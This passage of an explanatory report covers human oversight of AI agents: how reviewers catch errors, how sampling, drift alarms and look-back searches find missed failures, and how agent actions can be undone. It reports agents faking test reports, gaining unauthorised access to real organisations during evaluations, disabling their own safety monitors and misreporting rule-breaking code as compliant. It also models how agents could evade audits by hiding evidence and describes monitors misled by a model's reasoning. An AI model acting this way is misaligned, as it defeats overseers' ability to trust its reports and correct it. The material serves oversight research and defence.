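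People gave worse ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that adds delays to its approval prompts should expect complaints. Perhaps more users will also switch the prompts off, as many users of coding agents already do. The designs also helped people who enjoy difficult thinking more than people who don't.

Asking people to answer first is practical for a doctor reading a scan, since she could have diagnosed the patient anyway. It is much less practical for someone supervising an agent, because working out every command before seeing the agent's version would mean doing most of the agent's work. She could still answer first for a few consequential actions, such as by deciding which records a deletion should affect before reading the command.

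### How far this applies to agents

These experiments mostly concern single recommendations about a price, a review or a patient. Someone reviewing an agent's work may instead have to judge a long series of actions, accompanied by reasoning that a language model wrote.

People probably also tend to agree with systems that explain their actions. The closest comparison is the logic questions in Bansal and colleagues' study, for which a researcher wrote a plausible argument for every answer, including the wrong ones. A language model can likewise write a fluent argument for almost any action, and the reader has to find any flaw in it.

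*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) describes a more direct test that randomly assigned physicians to receive no advice or one of three kinds of language-model advice, one of which included the model's chain of thought. Each group had 23 to 30 people. The test measured diagnostic accuracy, which can rise because physicians follow good advice more often, even if they catch no more of the bad advice. An organisation worried about undetected failures needs separate results for the cases where the model was wrong.

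Errors were also far more common in the experiments than they are likely to be in an agent's routine work. The AI was wrong on 20% of mazes, 16% of reviews and 35% of logic questions, and half of the AI predictions shown to the clinicians in Jabbour's study came from biased models. If only one action in 1,000 is harmful (*p* = 0.001), a check that takes 50 cents' worth of effort is worthwhile only if the harm would exceed $500. A reviewer who stops reading prompts may therefore be making a sensible choice about each one, even though the company would lose a great deal if the reviewer approved the wrong one.

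Some of an agent's work is easier to check than a diagnosis. A coding agent can supply a test that fails before its change and passes afterwards. The reviewer has to run the test outside the agent's control, because an agent may fake its reports, as Replit's did. She also needs to know that the test covers what she cares about. A test of whether an app runs won't reveal that the logic of its access check is reversed.

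### Giving people reasons to doubt

*Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2022) addresses the problem that people often can't check a system's output themselves. Officials at the Dutch tax agency, for example, at first saw only whether its software had labelled a benefits application suspicious. The paper proposes that designers look for reasons to doubt an output, called defeaters, and show them to the user. An undercutting defeater is information that the system is unreliable in this case. A rebutting defeater is independent evidence that the output is wrong.

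Suppose that half of the patients in a hospital unit have pneumonia. A model flags 90% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. When it flags a patient, the odds of pneumonia become

odds before × P(flag | pneumonia) / P(flag | no pneumonia) = 1 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 9,

which is a probability of 90%.

Now suppose the software warns that the X-ray came from a type of scanner missing from the training data. On such images, the model flags 60% of patients with pneumonia and 40% of those without it. The odds that a flagged patient has pneumonia are then only 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, a probability of 60%. The warning is an undercutting defeater, which means it removes most of the reason to believe the model without being evidence that the patient is healthy. The doctor should therefore diagnose the patient almost as if the model hadn't been used.

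As an example of a rebutting defeater, suppose the scanner is familiar but a blood test comes back negative, which happens in 10% of patients with pneumonia and 80% of those without it. If the test and the model make their mistakes independently, the odds of pneumonia are 9 × 0.1 / 0.8 = 1.125, a probability of about 53%. Two fairly reliable sources now disagree, so the doctor needs more evidence before she can side with either.

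The red message about the three-bathroom apartment was an undercutting defeater, and it worked. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp also count some explanations as undercutting defeaters, such as a map showing that a model labelled an animal a cat because of the grass around it. Jabbour's heat maps of bones were similar, but they didn't help clinicians significantly. A likely reason for the difference is that the red message stated the problem in words, while clinicians had to work out what a coloured patch over the bones meant.

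A reason to doubt a conclusion also has to reach the right person in time. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp describe how the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board after mistaking it for a military aircraft. The ship carried a schedule of commercial flights, and its instruments showed that the plane was climbing rather than descending to attack. But the area's four time zones confused the operator checking the schedule, and the altitude was displayed far from the screen that tracked the plane's route.

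Warnings can also be false alarms. Suppose a system is wrong in 1% of 10,000 cases, and a warning appears for 80% of its wrong outputs and 5% of its right ones. Users will see 80 correct warnings and 495 false alarms, so about one warning in seven is correct. The apartment experiment avoided this problem because the researchers knew which apartments to flag. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp do not specify how strong a defeater should be before the user sees it, though they expect the answer to depend on the stakes.

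### What to show an agent's reviewer

An explanation is most likely to help a person catch errors when she can check it against something she can see or already knows, and when checking is much faster than doing the task herself. She also needs a reason to make the effort, and the error has to show up in what she checks. An accurate description of how the model computed its answer may meet none of these conditions.

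The airline agent that was about to cancel a booking shared by two sisters might explain that the customer had asked to cancel her flight. This was true and would probably have reassured a reviewer. A separate program could instead list everyone who would lose a seat, next to the name of the customer who made the request. The reviewer would see two names on the list where she expected one, which contradicts the agent's claim to be cancelling only the customer's travel. She can understand this without knowing anything about the model.

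An experiment with realistic agent work could test whether people would catch more errors this way. Researchers could recruit 1,000 people who supervise agents and have each review 200 proposed actions, two of which are harmful. One group would see only the actions. A second would also see the agent's reasoning, a third would instead see reasoning taken from similar actions, and a fourth would see an independent list of each action's effects. The researchers would measure how many harmful actions each group stopped, how many harmless ones it stopped by mistake, and how long it took.

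Giving some participants mismatched reasoning would show whether people use an explanation's content or are merely reassured by having one. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes a small test of this kind, in which clinicians unknowingly received scrambled explanations for ten cases. An experiment with 250 people in each group would yield 500 decisions about harmful actions per group. That is enough to distinguish a group that stops 60% of the harmful actions from one that stops 50%, but not to detect a difference of two percentage points.

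If people stopped no more harmful actions when shown the agent's real reasoning than when shown reasoning from another case, companies would have little reason to include the real reasoning in approval prompts. They might still want to store it for investigators, who have more time to check whether it is true.

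## Can failures that nobody noticed be found?

Even a reviewer who would recognise every harmful action can't stop the ones she never looks at. Under limited oversight, people check only a small fraction of actions, so the time it takes to find a failure depends largely on how they choose which ones to check.

### How long random review takes

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and gets 0.1% of them wrong, which makes ten errors a day. Reviewers check 100 actions a day, chosen at random. The chance that they have found at least one error after *n* reviews is

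1 − (1 − *p* × *r*)ⁿ

where *p* is the error rate and *r* is the share of errors that reviewers recognise when they look at them. The chance reaches 95% when *n* is about 3/(*p* × *r*). For reviewers who recognise every error, that is 3,000 reviews, or 30 days, and by then the agent has made about 300 errors. If they recognise only half, they need 60 days, and the agent makes about 600.

The number of errors by that point is 3/(*f* × *r*), where *f* is the share of actions that people review. This number does not depend on the error rate. A fault that affects one action in 100,000 would take about eight years to find instead of a month, but the agent would again have made about 300 errors. A company that can tolerate only 30 errors of some kind therefore has to review a tenth of the actions that could contain them, however rare the errors are.

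Reviewers can find errors sooner if they know where errors are likely. Suppose 5% of the agent's actions, such as payments and deletions, contain 80% of its errors. If all 100 daily reviews go to those actions, the reviewers have a 95% chance of finding an error within two days, by which time the agent will have made about 20. But they would learn nothing about the other 95% of actions, so it makes sense to keep some reviews random in case the company has misjudged where errors are likely.

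The agent shouldn't choose which cases go into a random sample for human review. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) describes a test in which researchers told four language models to send about 1% of customer requests to human review, at random. When the requests had no identifying number, the models sent none of 384 to review. In another 2,304 answers, they chose review 78 times, each time following a pattern in the identifier, such as a request number divisible by 100. A sender who knew the pattern and controlled the numbers could avoid review. The researchers had picked identifiers that would expose such patterns, so the count of 78 is a poor guide to how often the models would choose review in practice. An ordinary random-number generator avoids the problem.

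*r* is the hardest number to know. People can see a sign of failure and misjudge it, as OpenAI's on-call staff did when an alert on 27 June led them to the agents' message board.

### Watching for drift

If a company learns the right answers for many cases each day, it can look for a change in the number of errors instead of waiting for a striking one. The cumulative-sum rule, which factories have long used to catch machines going out of adjustment, keeps a running total:

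Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − *k*)

Here xₜ is the number of errors on day *t*, and *k* is a little above the normal number. On a normal day the total falls or stays at zero. When the number of errors stays slightly above *k* for several days, the excess adds up, and an alarm sounds once the total passes a limit *h*.

Suppose a fraud model makes about 20 errors in every 1,000 transactions that investigators check, and the company sets *k* at 23 and *h* at 20. Then thieves change their methods, and the average rises to about 26:

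| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 19 | 27 | 25 | 28 | 24 | 28 | 27 |
| Running total | 0 | 4 | 6 | 11 | 12 | 17 | 21 |

The alarm sounds on day 7. No single day was unusual, since chance alone would sometimes produce 28 errors, and an alarm set to sound on any day with more than 33 errors would not have sounded all week. A lower limit would catch the change sooner but cause more false alarms.

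The rule needs xₜ, so somebody has to know the right answers. A lender that waits three years to learn about defaults would get its alarm three years late, and would get no alarm about applicants it wrongly refused. Companies often track a substitute, such as the average score, because it is available immediately. The average score can reveal a change in the applicants, but not a change in how often applicants with a given score default.

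A model can also start failing for one group while its average error rate stays the same. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 transactions come from a new payment app. After retraining, errors on those 50 rise from one a day to five, while errors on the rest fall from 19 to 15. The total is still 20, so the running total stays near zero. A separate chart for each app would reveal the problem within days. But a company with 200 charts, each giving a false alarm once in 1,000 days, would have to investigate a false alarm every five days, and it would still miss failures in a group that nobody had thought to chart.

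### A sepsis model and three faults in Claude

Sometimes the right answers exist, but nobody compares them with the model's predictions. Hundreds of hospitals used a model sold by Epic, which also supplies hospitals with record-keeping software, to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model's scores against the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

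Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the threshold the researchers examined, the model would have flagged 18% of all stays, with about one alert in eight correct, and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis.

Those figures come from one health system and depend on how the researchers defined sepsis. But any hospital with the scores and the patients' later diagnoses could have made the same comparison, without access to the model's workings. Staff would have had trouble noticing the problem in ordinary work, because a missed case looks like any other patient who becomes ill. They would have noticed the annoying false alerts, but couldn't have told from them how many patients the model was missing.

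Tests can miss a fault that affects only some of a system's work. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made its Claude models give worse answers in August and early September 2025. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts. The third, in software that prepares the models to run on certain chips, could make them choose badly among possible next words.

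The misrouting began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If it had lowered test scores on those requests by ten points, the average score would have fallen by 0.08 points, too little to distinguish from chance. After a routine change on 29 August, the share of requests affected rose sharply, reaching 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages also tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a far higher share of their requests misrouted than the average.

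Users complained that Claude's answers had got worse, while Anthropic's tests showed little. The company explained that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a test that scores the final answer may miss them. The three faults also overlapped and caused different symptoms on different machines, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Complaints were the better signal here because people could see the decline. They would be much less useful for finding wrong loan refusals, since an applicant may assume the lender was right.

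### Searching old records

A look-back review searches past records for failures that people missed at the time. Anthropic began one on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By 24 July it had found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

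The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July, and the two it reached had not noticed anything. One incident had exposed several hundred rows of a company's live data.

Random review would probably have missed all six runs. If people had read 1% of the runs, they would have had about a 6% chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of including any of the six. For a 95% chance, they would have had to read about 39% of them, or roughly 55,000 runs, each of which can last for hours. Searching for a particular kind of failure is far more efficient, but someone first has to know what to search for. In this case, the idea came from another company's disaster.

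The search relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and the agents missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while collecting material for METR. They included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. That failure had gone unnoticed for about seven months, so a company that deleted its logs after 90 days could not have found it.

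Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. Finding all four is encouraging, but a search that misses half of such incidents would still do so about 6% of the time, and the searchers already knew what those four looked like. Anthropic later extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

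OpenAI's review is larger. Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* that the company is working backwards, month by month, through about 50 petabytes of records from training and testing. It starts with a broad search, followed by three rounds of AI review, and human investigators then look at each remaining case. The review uses about 7,000 processors and costs more than half a million dollars a day.

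By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. It sends a notice if an agent bypassed security controls without authorisation or affected the availability of a service, and it prefers to send one when in doubt. Some of these cases involved exposed passwords, while others were closer to spam. OpenAI says a notice doesn't mean anybody's private information was accessed. A month into the review, it had found no other break-in on the scale of the one at Hugging Face, but it expected more cases.

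On 29 September, OpenAI discovered that its agents had taken non-public historical data about bushfires from a New South Wales government website in June, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which relays a report in the Guardian. It was the sixth Australian government site on the list. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 showing a "loss of control", ITPro reported. That is an allegation in a lawsuit. Subtracting 80 from 100 would not give the number of minor cases, because an incident may involve several organisations or none.

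Outsiders have also found traces of what agents did. Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers found nearly 30 edits by agents on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. The agents had left links there to help one another with tasks. Agents had also left database queries and one user's access key in a log that anyone could read on a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University.

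Two separate searches can help estimate how many failures both missed. Suppose a company finds 100 incidents and outsiders find 20, ten of which are also on the company's list. The company has found half of the outsiders' incidents. If it found the same share of all incidents, the total is about 200. This estimate is probably too low, because both searches tend to find the most conspicuous incidents.

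### When a model does the searching

Nobody can read 9.2 million transcripts, so reviews this large depend on models, and the transcripts can mislead those models. Anthropic replayed its incidents through one of its newer monitors. In the case involving Claude Mythos 5, which had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions. It flagged about 50% when researchers removed Claude Mythos 5's written reasoning and left only the messages, commands and results.

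Removing the reasoning doesn't always help. In another of the incidents, the monitor would probably have caught the attack only because the model's reasoning described the harm the model was causing. The monitor flagged nothing when it saw only the commands and results. An investigator could run the monitor with and without the reasoning and examine whatever either version flags, though this would produce more false alarms.

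False alarms soon become the main constraint. If a scan wrongly flags one transcript in 1,000, it produces 481,000 false alarms from 481 million transcripts. Ten investigators each clearing 50 a day would need more than two and a half years to review them. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) describes the same difficulty for regulators, using an economic model in which partial investment in AI detection can cause congestion instead of deterring violations. In the model, when people must review every flag, the false-alarm rate matters as much as how much the system detects.

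### Agents that expect an audit

A loan model behaves the same way whether or not anyone will check its decision, but an agent that can work out which actions people will review may behave differently on the rest. *Blindfold* (2026) summarises a result by the economists Gans and Holden that random oversight deters an agent pursuing its own advantage only if the agent can't learn before it acts whether a check is coming. If a company audits every hundredth action, an agent that knows the schedule can misbehave on the other 99 without being checked.

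Even unpredictable audits can encourage an agent to hide its violations. Suppose an agent has 1,000 chances to break a rule, with gains spread evenly from 0 to 20 points. It loses 100 points if caught. An audit detects an open violation 90% of the time, but the agent can give up five points to hide the evidence, which lowers the detection rate to 20%.

If the company audits 5% of actions, an open violation costs the agent 0.05 × 0.9 × 100 = 4.5 points on average. Hiding it would cost 0.05 × 0.2 × 100 + 5 = 6 points, so it doesn't bother, and it breaks the rule whenever it stands to gain more than 4.5. At an audit rate of 20%, an open violation costs 18 points and a hidden one only 9. The agent now breaks the rule less often, but it hides every violation that remains. The last column shows what happens if it can't hide the evidence:

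| | 5% audited | 20% audited, evidence can be hidden | 20% audited, evidence can't be hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 775 | 550 | 100 |
| Violations found | 35 | 22 | 18 |

Quadrupling the number of audits reduces violations by less than a third. The auditors find almost as many violations when there are 100 as when there are 550, so the company can't tell from their count which is the case. Protecting the evidence helps much more than adding audits.

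*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by using the Hugging Face break-in to model checks on where an agent got its answer. In its model, a more credible check gives the agent a stronger incentive to tamper with the evidence.

It is less clear whether language models respond to audits as these calculations assume. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports an experiment in which some coding agents passed their tests by ignoring the specification. In the study's registered part, the threat of a review deterred only one of the models, whereas a single sentence stating the rule stopped the cheating in all of them. A company should try stating the rule first, though an instruction that works in an experiment may not keep working throughout a long and difficult task.

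The same study found that 22% of the agents' reports described rule-breaking code as compliant, and 33% of the solutions disguised a special case as a general rule. Anyone relying on the reports would have missed some of the cheating. The researchers could find it because they kept a record of every action where the agents couldn't reach it. Agents sometimes interfere with monitoring in real work too. Two of OpenAI's agents did so in October 2026, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

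Some checks don't depend on the agent's account. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) considers an agent that matches invoices with orders and deliveries. An outside firm that repeats the matching with fixed rules is certain to find a duplicate invoice, whatever the agent wrote about it. If each log entry depends cryptographically on earlier ones, the firm will also detect any rewriting of the log. These conclusions follow from the audit's design, and nobody has yet tested them in a working company.

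A company can also plant false data, such as a password that no legitimate task requires, and raise an alarm if anyone uses it. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* quotes Gans as suggesting that the mere possibility of such traps may make agents more cautious. These traps catch an agent that accesses something it shouldn't, but not one that cancels the wrong passenger's seat.

### What a search that finds nothing proves

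Suppose reviewers check 3,000 random actions from one month and find no errors. They can then be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/(*n* × *r*), where *n* is the number of actions checked and *r* is the share of errors that reviewers recognise. If they recognise every error, this limit is 0.1%, so an agent taking 10,000 actions a day could still have made nearly 300 errors that month. If they recognise half, it could have made nearly 600. The result doesn't cover actions that were never recorded or the period after the review, which matters if the system has been retrained since.

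Searching every record removes the uncertainty of sampling, but the search can still miss failures. If it has a 50% chance of recognising each failure and finds nothing, there could be four failures in the records. If the chance is only 10%, there could be 28. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for customers, warns that the company's monitoring can miss problems. A company that reports a clean search should therefore say what share of failures the search would catch.

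It can measure this by planting errors. Airport security staff face a version of this test when software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. For an agent, an investigator could copy a large set of action records, insert 100 altered ones, and give them all to reviewers who don't know which are false. If the reviewers find 60, their recognition rate is about 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 50% to 69%. If they also find 12 real errors in the same records, the true number is probably around

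12 / 0.6 = 20,

so about eight remain.

The estimate is accurate only if reviewers find planted errors about as often as real ones. If they find 90% of the planted errors but only 30% of the real ones, the company will estimate 13 real errors when there are about 40. In *AuditBench*, how easily an investigator found a hidden behaviour depended heavily on how researchers had planted it. Investigators can reduce this problem by basing planted errors on ones that have already occurred, varying how obvious the planted ones are, and reporting the recognition rate for each kind separately. They should also plant few enough errors that reviewers don't start looking harder than usual.

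Replaying a real failure avoids having to invent one, but OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face break-in to test monitors it had improved after studying that same attack. A separate incident in September is better evidence because the developers hadn't rehearsed it. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a model reached the live internet through a configuration error during training, the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This is one success, however, and any failures that the monitoring missed would not appear in the report.

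An outside auditor could make such tests harder to prepare for by planting kinds of errors that the reviewers had never seen and changing them each year. The auditor could also publish the share of planted errors that the reviewers found. The tests would still include only failures that somebody had imagined.

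## Can the effects of an error be undone?

Suppose an airline's AI agent misreads a notice about a timetable change and cancels 200 bookings on flights that are still running. Staff discover the mistake a week later. The airline can restore 150 of the bookings because the seats are still free. It has resold another 30 seats, so it has to find the original passengers other flights. The remaining 20 passengers were due to travel that week and have already missed their trips.

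Giving back the 150 seats is restoration. Finding other flights for the 30 is compensation, a new action that offsets an effect the airline can't reverse. The airline can refund the last 20 passengers and pay them damages, but it can't reverse the effect on someone who missed a wedding on Tuesday.

The size of each group depends on how quickly someone finds the error. In that week the airline resold 30 of the 180 seats on flights that hadn't left, which is about 2.6% of the unsold seats each day. At that rate it could restore only 46% of the 180 after 30 days, and more of the flights would have left by then. Random review of 100 actions a day can easily take that long to find an error.

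Even the 150 passengers may not get back exactly what they had. Each received a cancellation email, and some may have booked with another airline. Besides correcting the database, the airline has to contact the passengers and pay any costs they incurred because of the email.

### Snapshots can erase later work

Replit recovered its customer's database from checkpoints, which are copies of data saved at particular moments. Other companies now sell similar tools for agents. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* describes one from Rubrik, a security company, that can restore files, databases and code to their state before an agent changed them. Devvret Rishi, a manager at Rubrik, warned that bank transfers and actions outside a company's own systems are harder to reverse.

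The airline could restore last week's copy of its booking database. That would bring back the 200 bookings, but it would also delete every booking customers had made since, including those of the 30 people who bought the resold seats.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, a preprint from November, tested this problem on text files. An agent edited a file after a program had saved the earlier version. In some tests, somebody else then edited the file too. The researchers tried three ways of removing the agent's edit:

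| Later edit by somebody else | Restore the saved file | Restore only if nobody has edited since | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Works | Works | Works |
| In another paragraph | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file for a person to fix | Removes only the agent's edit |
| On the same line | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file for a person to fix | Leaves the file for a person to fix |

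A three-way merge compares the saved version, the agent's version and the current one to separate the agent's changes from anyone else's. If the agent and someone else changed the same line, the merge can't determine which words to keep.

They found the same danger in other tools. In Git, which programmers use to record versions of their code, an instruction to go back one version removed a colleague's later version and left the agent's version in place. In a small database, an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table also erased that row, but the database looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. A check that only compared the database with its earlier state would have reported a successful repair.

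Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to expose particular weaknesses, so the results don't show how often restoration destroys work. Nobody edited a file during the repair, though such an edit could cause further trouble. The airline would still do better to reverse the cancellations one at a time, reinstating each booking only if its seat is free.

### Delaying an action or preparing its opposite

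An organisation can also prepare for reversal before an agent acts. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use this idea to design software that runs a language model's actions. They argue that people often find it easier to judge a result than proposed code. An agent could therefore act first and let a person check afterwards, provided the person can reverse the action or the possible damage is small.

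For databases, their software offers two methods. One uses a transaction, a group of changes that a database applies together or not at all. The software leaves the transaction unfinished until the user approves it, and if the user refuses, the database discards the changes. This method is dependable, but other users of the database may have to wait for the decision.

With the other method, the agent makes the change at once and the software keeps a command for reversing it. Nobody has to wait, but a language model writes the reversing command and may get it wrong. The software first tests both commands on a small imitation of the database. The model also writes the imitation, so it could repeat the same mistake there and the test would still pass.

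For online services, the software keeps a table of actions and their opposites. If an action isn't in the table, the model proposes an opposite and the software records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues accept that the model may be wrong once for each new action. Such a mistake is tolerable for a chat message but not for a payment, so developers can fill in the table beforehand and restrict the agent to the actions in it. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC suggested a stricter arrangement to IT Brew, in which an ordinary script, rather than the agent, would carry out critical tasks and save an "undo file" containing the original state or the exact opposite command.

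Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be reversed. For these, the software limits what the agent may do, for instance by letting it read email but not send it.

A delay helps only if somebody checks for errors before it ends. If the airline had kept cancelled seats off sale for 24 hours, it could have recovered all 200 seats during that time, except those on flights leaving that day. But staff took a week to notice the error, so the delay alone would have saved few of them. A daily alert for unusual numbers of cancellations would have made the delay much more useful.

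### Sagas

Database transactions that run for a long time can delay shorter ones. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed dividing a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, that finish separately and let other users' transactions run in between. The database system guarantees that it will either complete every transaction in the saga or run compensating transactions to amend the ones that finished.

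If *T* is a step and *C* the action that compensates for it, a saga that fails after step *j* normally runs as

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

The airline's cancellation could be a saga with three steps:

| Step | Compensation |
|---|---|
| Release the seat | Take the seat back, or find another |
| Refund the fare | Charge the fare again |
| Email the customer | Send a correction |

If the refund fails, the system takes the seat back and doesn't send the email. A mistake found a week later is harder to repair. If the airline then undid the steps in reverse order, it would send the correction first and might promise a seat it had already resold. It should secure the seat, then write to the customer, and charge the fare only once she has agreed to travel.

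Compensation can also fail, for example because the customer's card has expired or every flight that day is full. Software usually resends a failed request with the same identifier, so that the receiving system can ignore duplicates. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model writes its request afresh each time, so a repeated request may not match the original. It also cites research in which agents restored to an earlier state could repeat payments they had already made. The airline can reduce this risk by having its booking system, not the agent, issue one identifier for each refund.

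### Restarting an agent from its mistake

An agent that has failed at a task may have to redo part of it, and restarting from the beginning wastes the steps it got right. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose a restarting point with a known chance of going back far enough.

They start with failed runs in which somebody has marked the decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake from which the agents could not recover. A language model gives every step a score for how likely it is to be that error. For each marked run, one version of the method calculates

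S = (sum of the scores from the decisive error to the last step) / (number of steps in the run)

It sorts the values of *S* from *n* marked runs and takes the one in position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

as a limit, *q*. Here α is the accepted chance of missing the error, and the brackets mean rounding up. With nine marked runs and α at 0.2, *q* is the eighth smallest value.

Given a new failed run, the method starts at the last step and adds earlier ones for as long as their total score, divided by the length of the run, stays at or below *q*. The agent restarts from the earliest step included. Suppose *q* is 0.23 and the airline's agent took five steps:

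| Step | Score | Total from here to the end, divided by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the notice | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| 2. Conclude that the flights are cancelled | 0.6 | 0.22 |
| 3. List the bookings | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 4. Cancel them | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 5. Email the customers | 0.2 | 0.04 |

Adding step 1 would take the total above 0.23, so the agent restarts from step 2.

The guarantee depends on the new run being of the same kind as the nine marked ones. If it is, its *S* is equally likely to be in any of the ten positions when all ten values are sorted, so it has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the eight smallest. In that case, the chosen steps include the error. This holds even if the scores are poor, though the agent may then have to repeat more steps. It may not hold if the agent's work has changed since people marked the runs.

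Feng and colleagues tested restarting on agents that had failed to solve school mathematics problems after the researchers planted an error. They used three sets of 100 runs, with errors mostly early, in the middle and late, respectively. With the method, the restarted agents solved 77%, 68% and 75% of the problems. Restarting from the single most suspicious step gave 76%, 67% and 71%, differences that could be due to chance. In the runs with early errors, the agents had to repeat 90% of their steps, so starting from the beginning would have taken little more work. The method didn't clearly produce more correct answers, so its advantage is its guarantee.

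The method also assumes that each run has one decisive error. Wang, Wen and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 34 of them, a second, independent fault contributed to the failure. They also found that returning the agents to their state just before the first fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agents would probably have repeated the mistake.

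Feng and colleagues partly address this by telling the restarted agents what went wrong and asking for a new plan. That may not help if the instructions are wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues used a language model to classify the runs. Other people had already marked the decisive error in 88 of them, and the model placed the first fault within one step of that error in 59% of those 88. But the researchers report no human check of the model's judgements about whether restoring the agents would have been enough, so the figure of 35 is provisional. Restarting an airline agent from step 2 would also still leave 200 customers with the wrong email. The sample provides little evidence about repairing such outside effects, because in 92 of the runs the agents didn't change any shared or external system.

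### Repairing the model and its memory

If the fault is in a model, the quickest repair is often to return to an earlier version, which developers usually keep. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it, because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The rollback changed the answers people received afterwards, but it did not undo anything they had already done on the model's advice.

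Restoring an earlier version loses more when a model retrains every night. If a fraud-detection model has been faulty for three weeks, the last good version was not trained on methods that thieves adopted during those weeks. The company may prefer to remove the bad data and retrain from the good version, but to do that it must know which records are bad and which versions of the model used them.

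Retraining a large language model from the beginning may cost too much. Researchers on machine unlearning look for cheaper ways to get a model close to what it would have been without certain data. For the simplest models this is exact. Suppose the airline predicts cancellations from its past average, and its records show 1,200 cancellations in 10,000 bookings. If 200 of those were the agent's mistakes, removing them gives

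(1,200 − 200) / (10,000 − 200) = 10.2%

instead of 12%. A neural network has no such total to subtract from. Training adjusts the same weights many times, and each adjustment depends on the earlier ones.

A developer can prepare for the removal of bad training records by splitting the data into ten parts, training a separate model on each and averaging their predictions. Removing one bad record then means retraining only one of the ten models. But each model learns from less data, and 200 bad records scattered at random would almost certainly affect all ten parts, so the developer would have to retrain every model.

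Other methods adjust a finished model until it stops giving the unwanted answers. It is hard to know whether this has removed the cause or only hidden it, and later training may bring the behaviour back. The best test compares the adjusted model with one retrained without the bad data, but these methods are used to avoid that retraining.

An agent's stored memory seems easier to repair because people can read and delete it, but the agent may already have used a false entry to write others. Suppose the airline's agent saved a note that a certain code means "flight cancelled", when it means "new departure time". The agent later included the note in a weekly summary, and a second agent copied the summary into its own instructions. Deleting the original note would leave both copies in place.

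If every entry lists the entries it came from, software can trace the damage:

1. Put the false entry on a list.
2. Add every entry that drew on something already on the list.
3. Repeat until there is nothing to add.
4. Block the listed entries, then rewrite those that are still needed from sources that aren't on the list.
5. Find the actions that relied on any of them.

This is much less useful if an agent reads its whole memory before each task, because nearly everything it writes afterwards will appear on the list.

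*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng et al., 2026) reviews 683 papers on agents that update their own memory, tools or models. Most of the work concerns keeping harmful content out or limiting its immediate effects. The review found little evidence on repairing what a bad entry has already influenced, or on whether the repair lasts once the agent starts learning again. One successful attack shows that a system is vulnerable, but showing that it has recovered requires checking every place where the bad entry could still have an effect. A test straight after the repair could miss an entry that the agent uses only once a month.

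### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Repairing a system may do very little for people it has already harmed. According to IamExpat's *Over 4.000 childcare benefit scandal victims still await Dutch aid*, the Dutch tax office falsely accused 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud between 2005 and 2019. Algorithmic profiling was central to the accusations, and the office improperly treated dual nationality and foreign origin as signs of possible fraud. Many families lost their homes and jobs.

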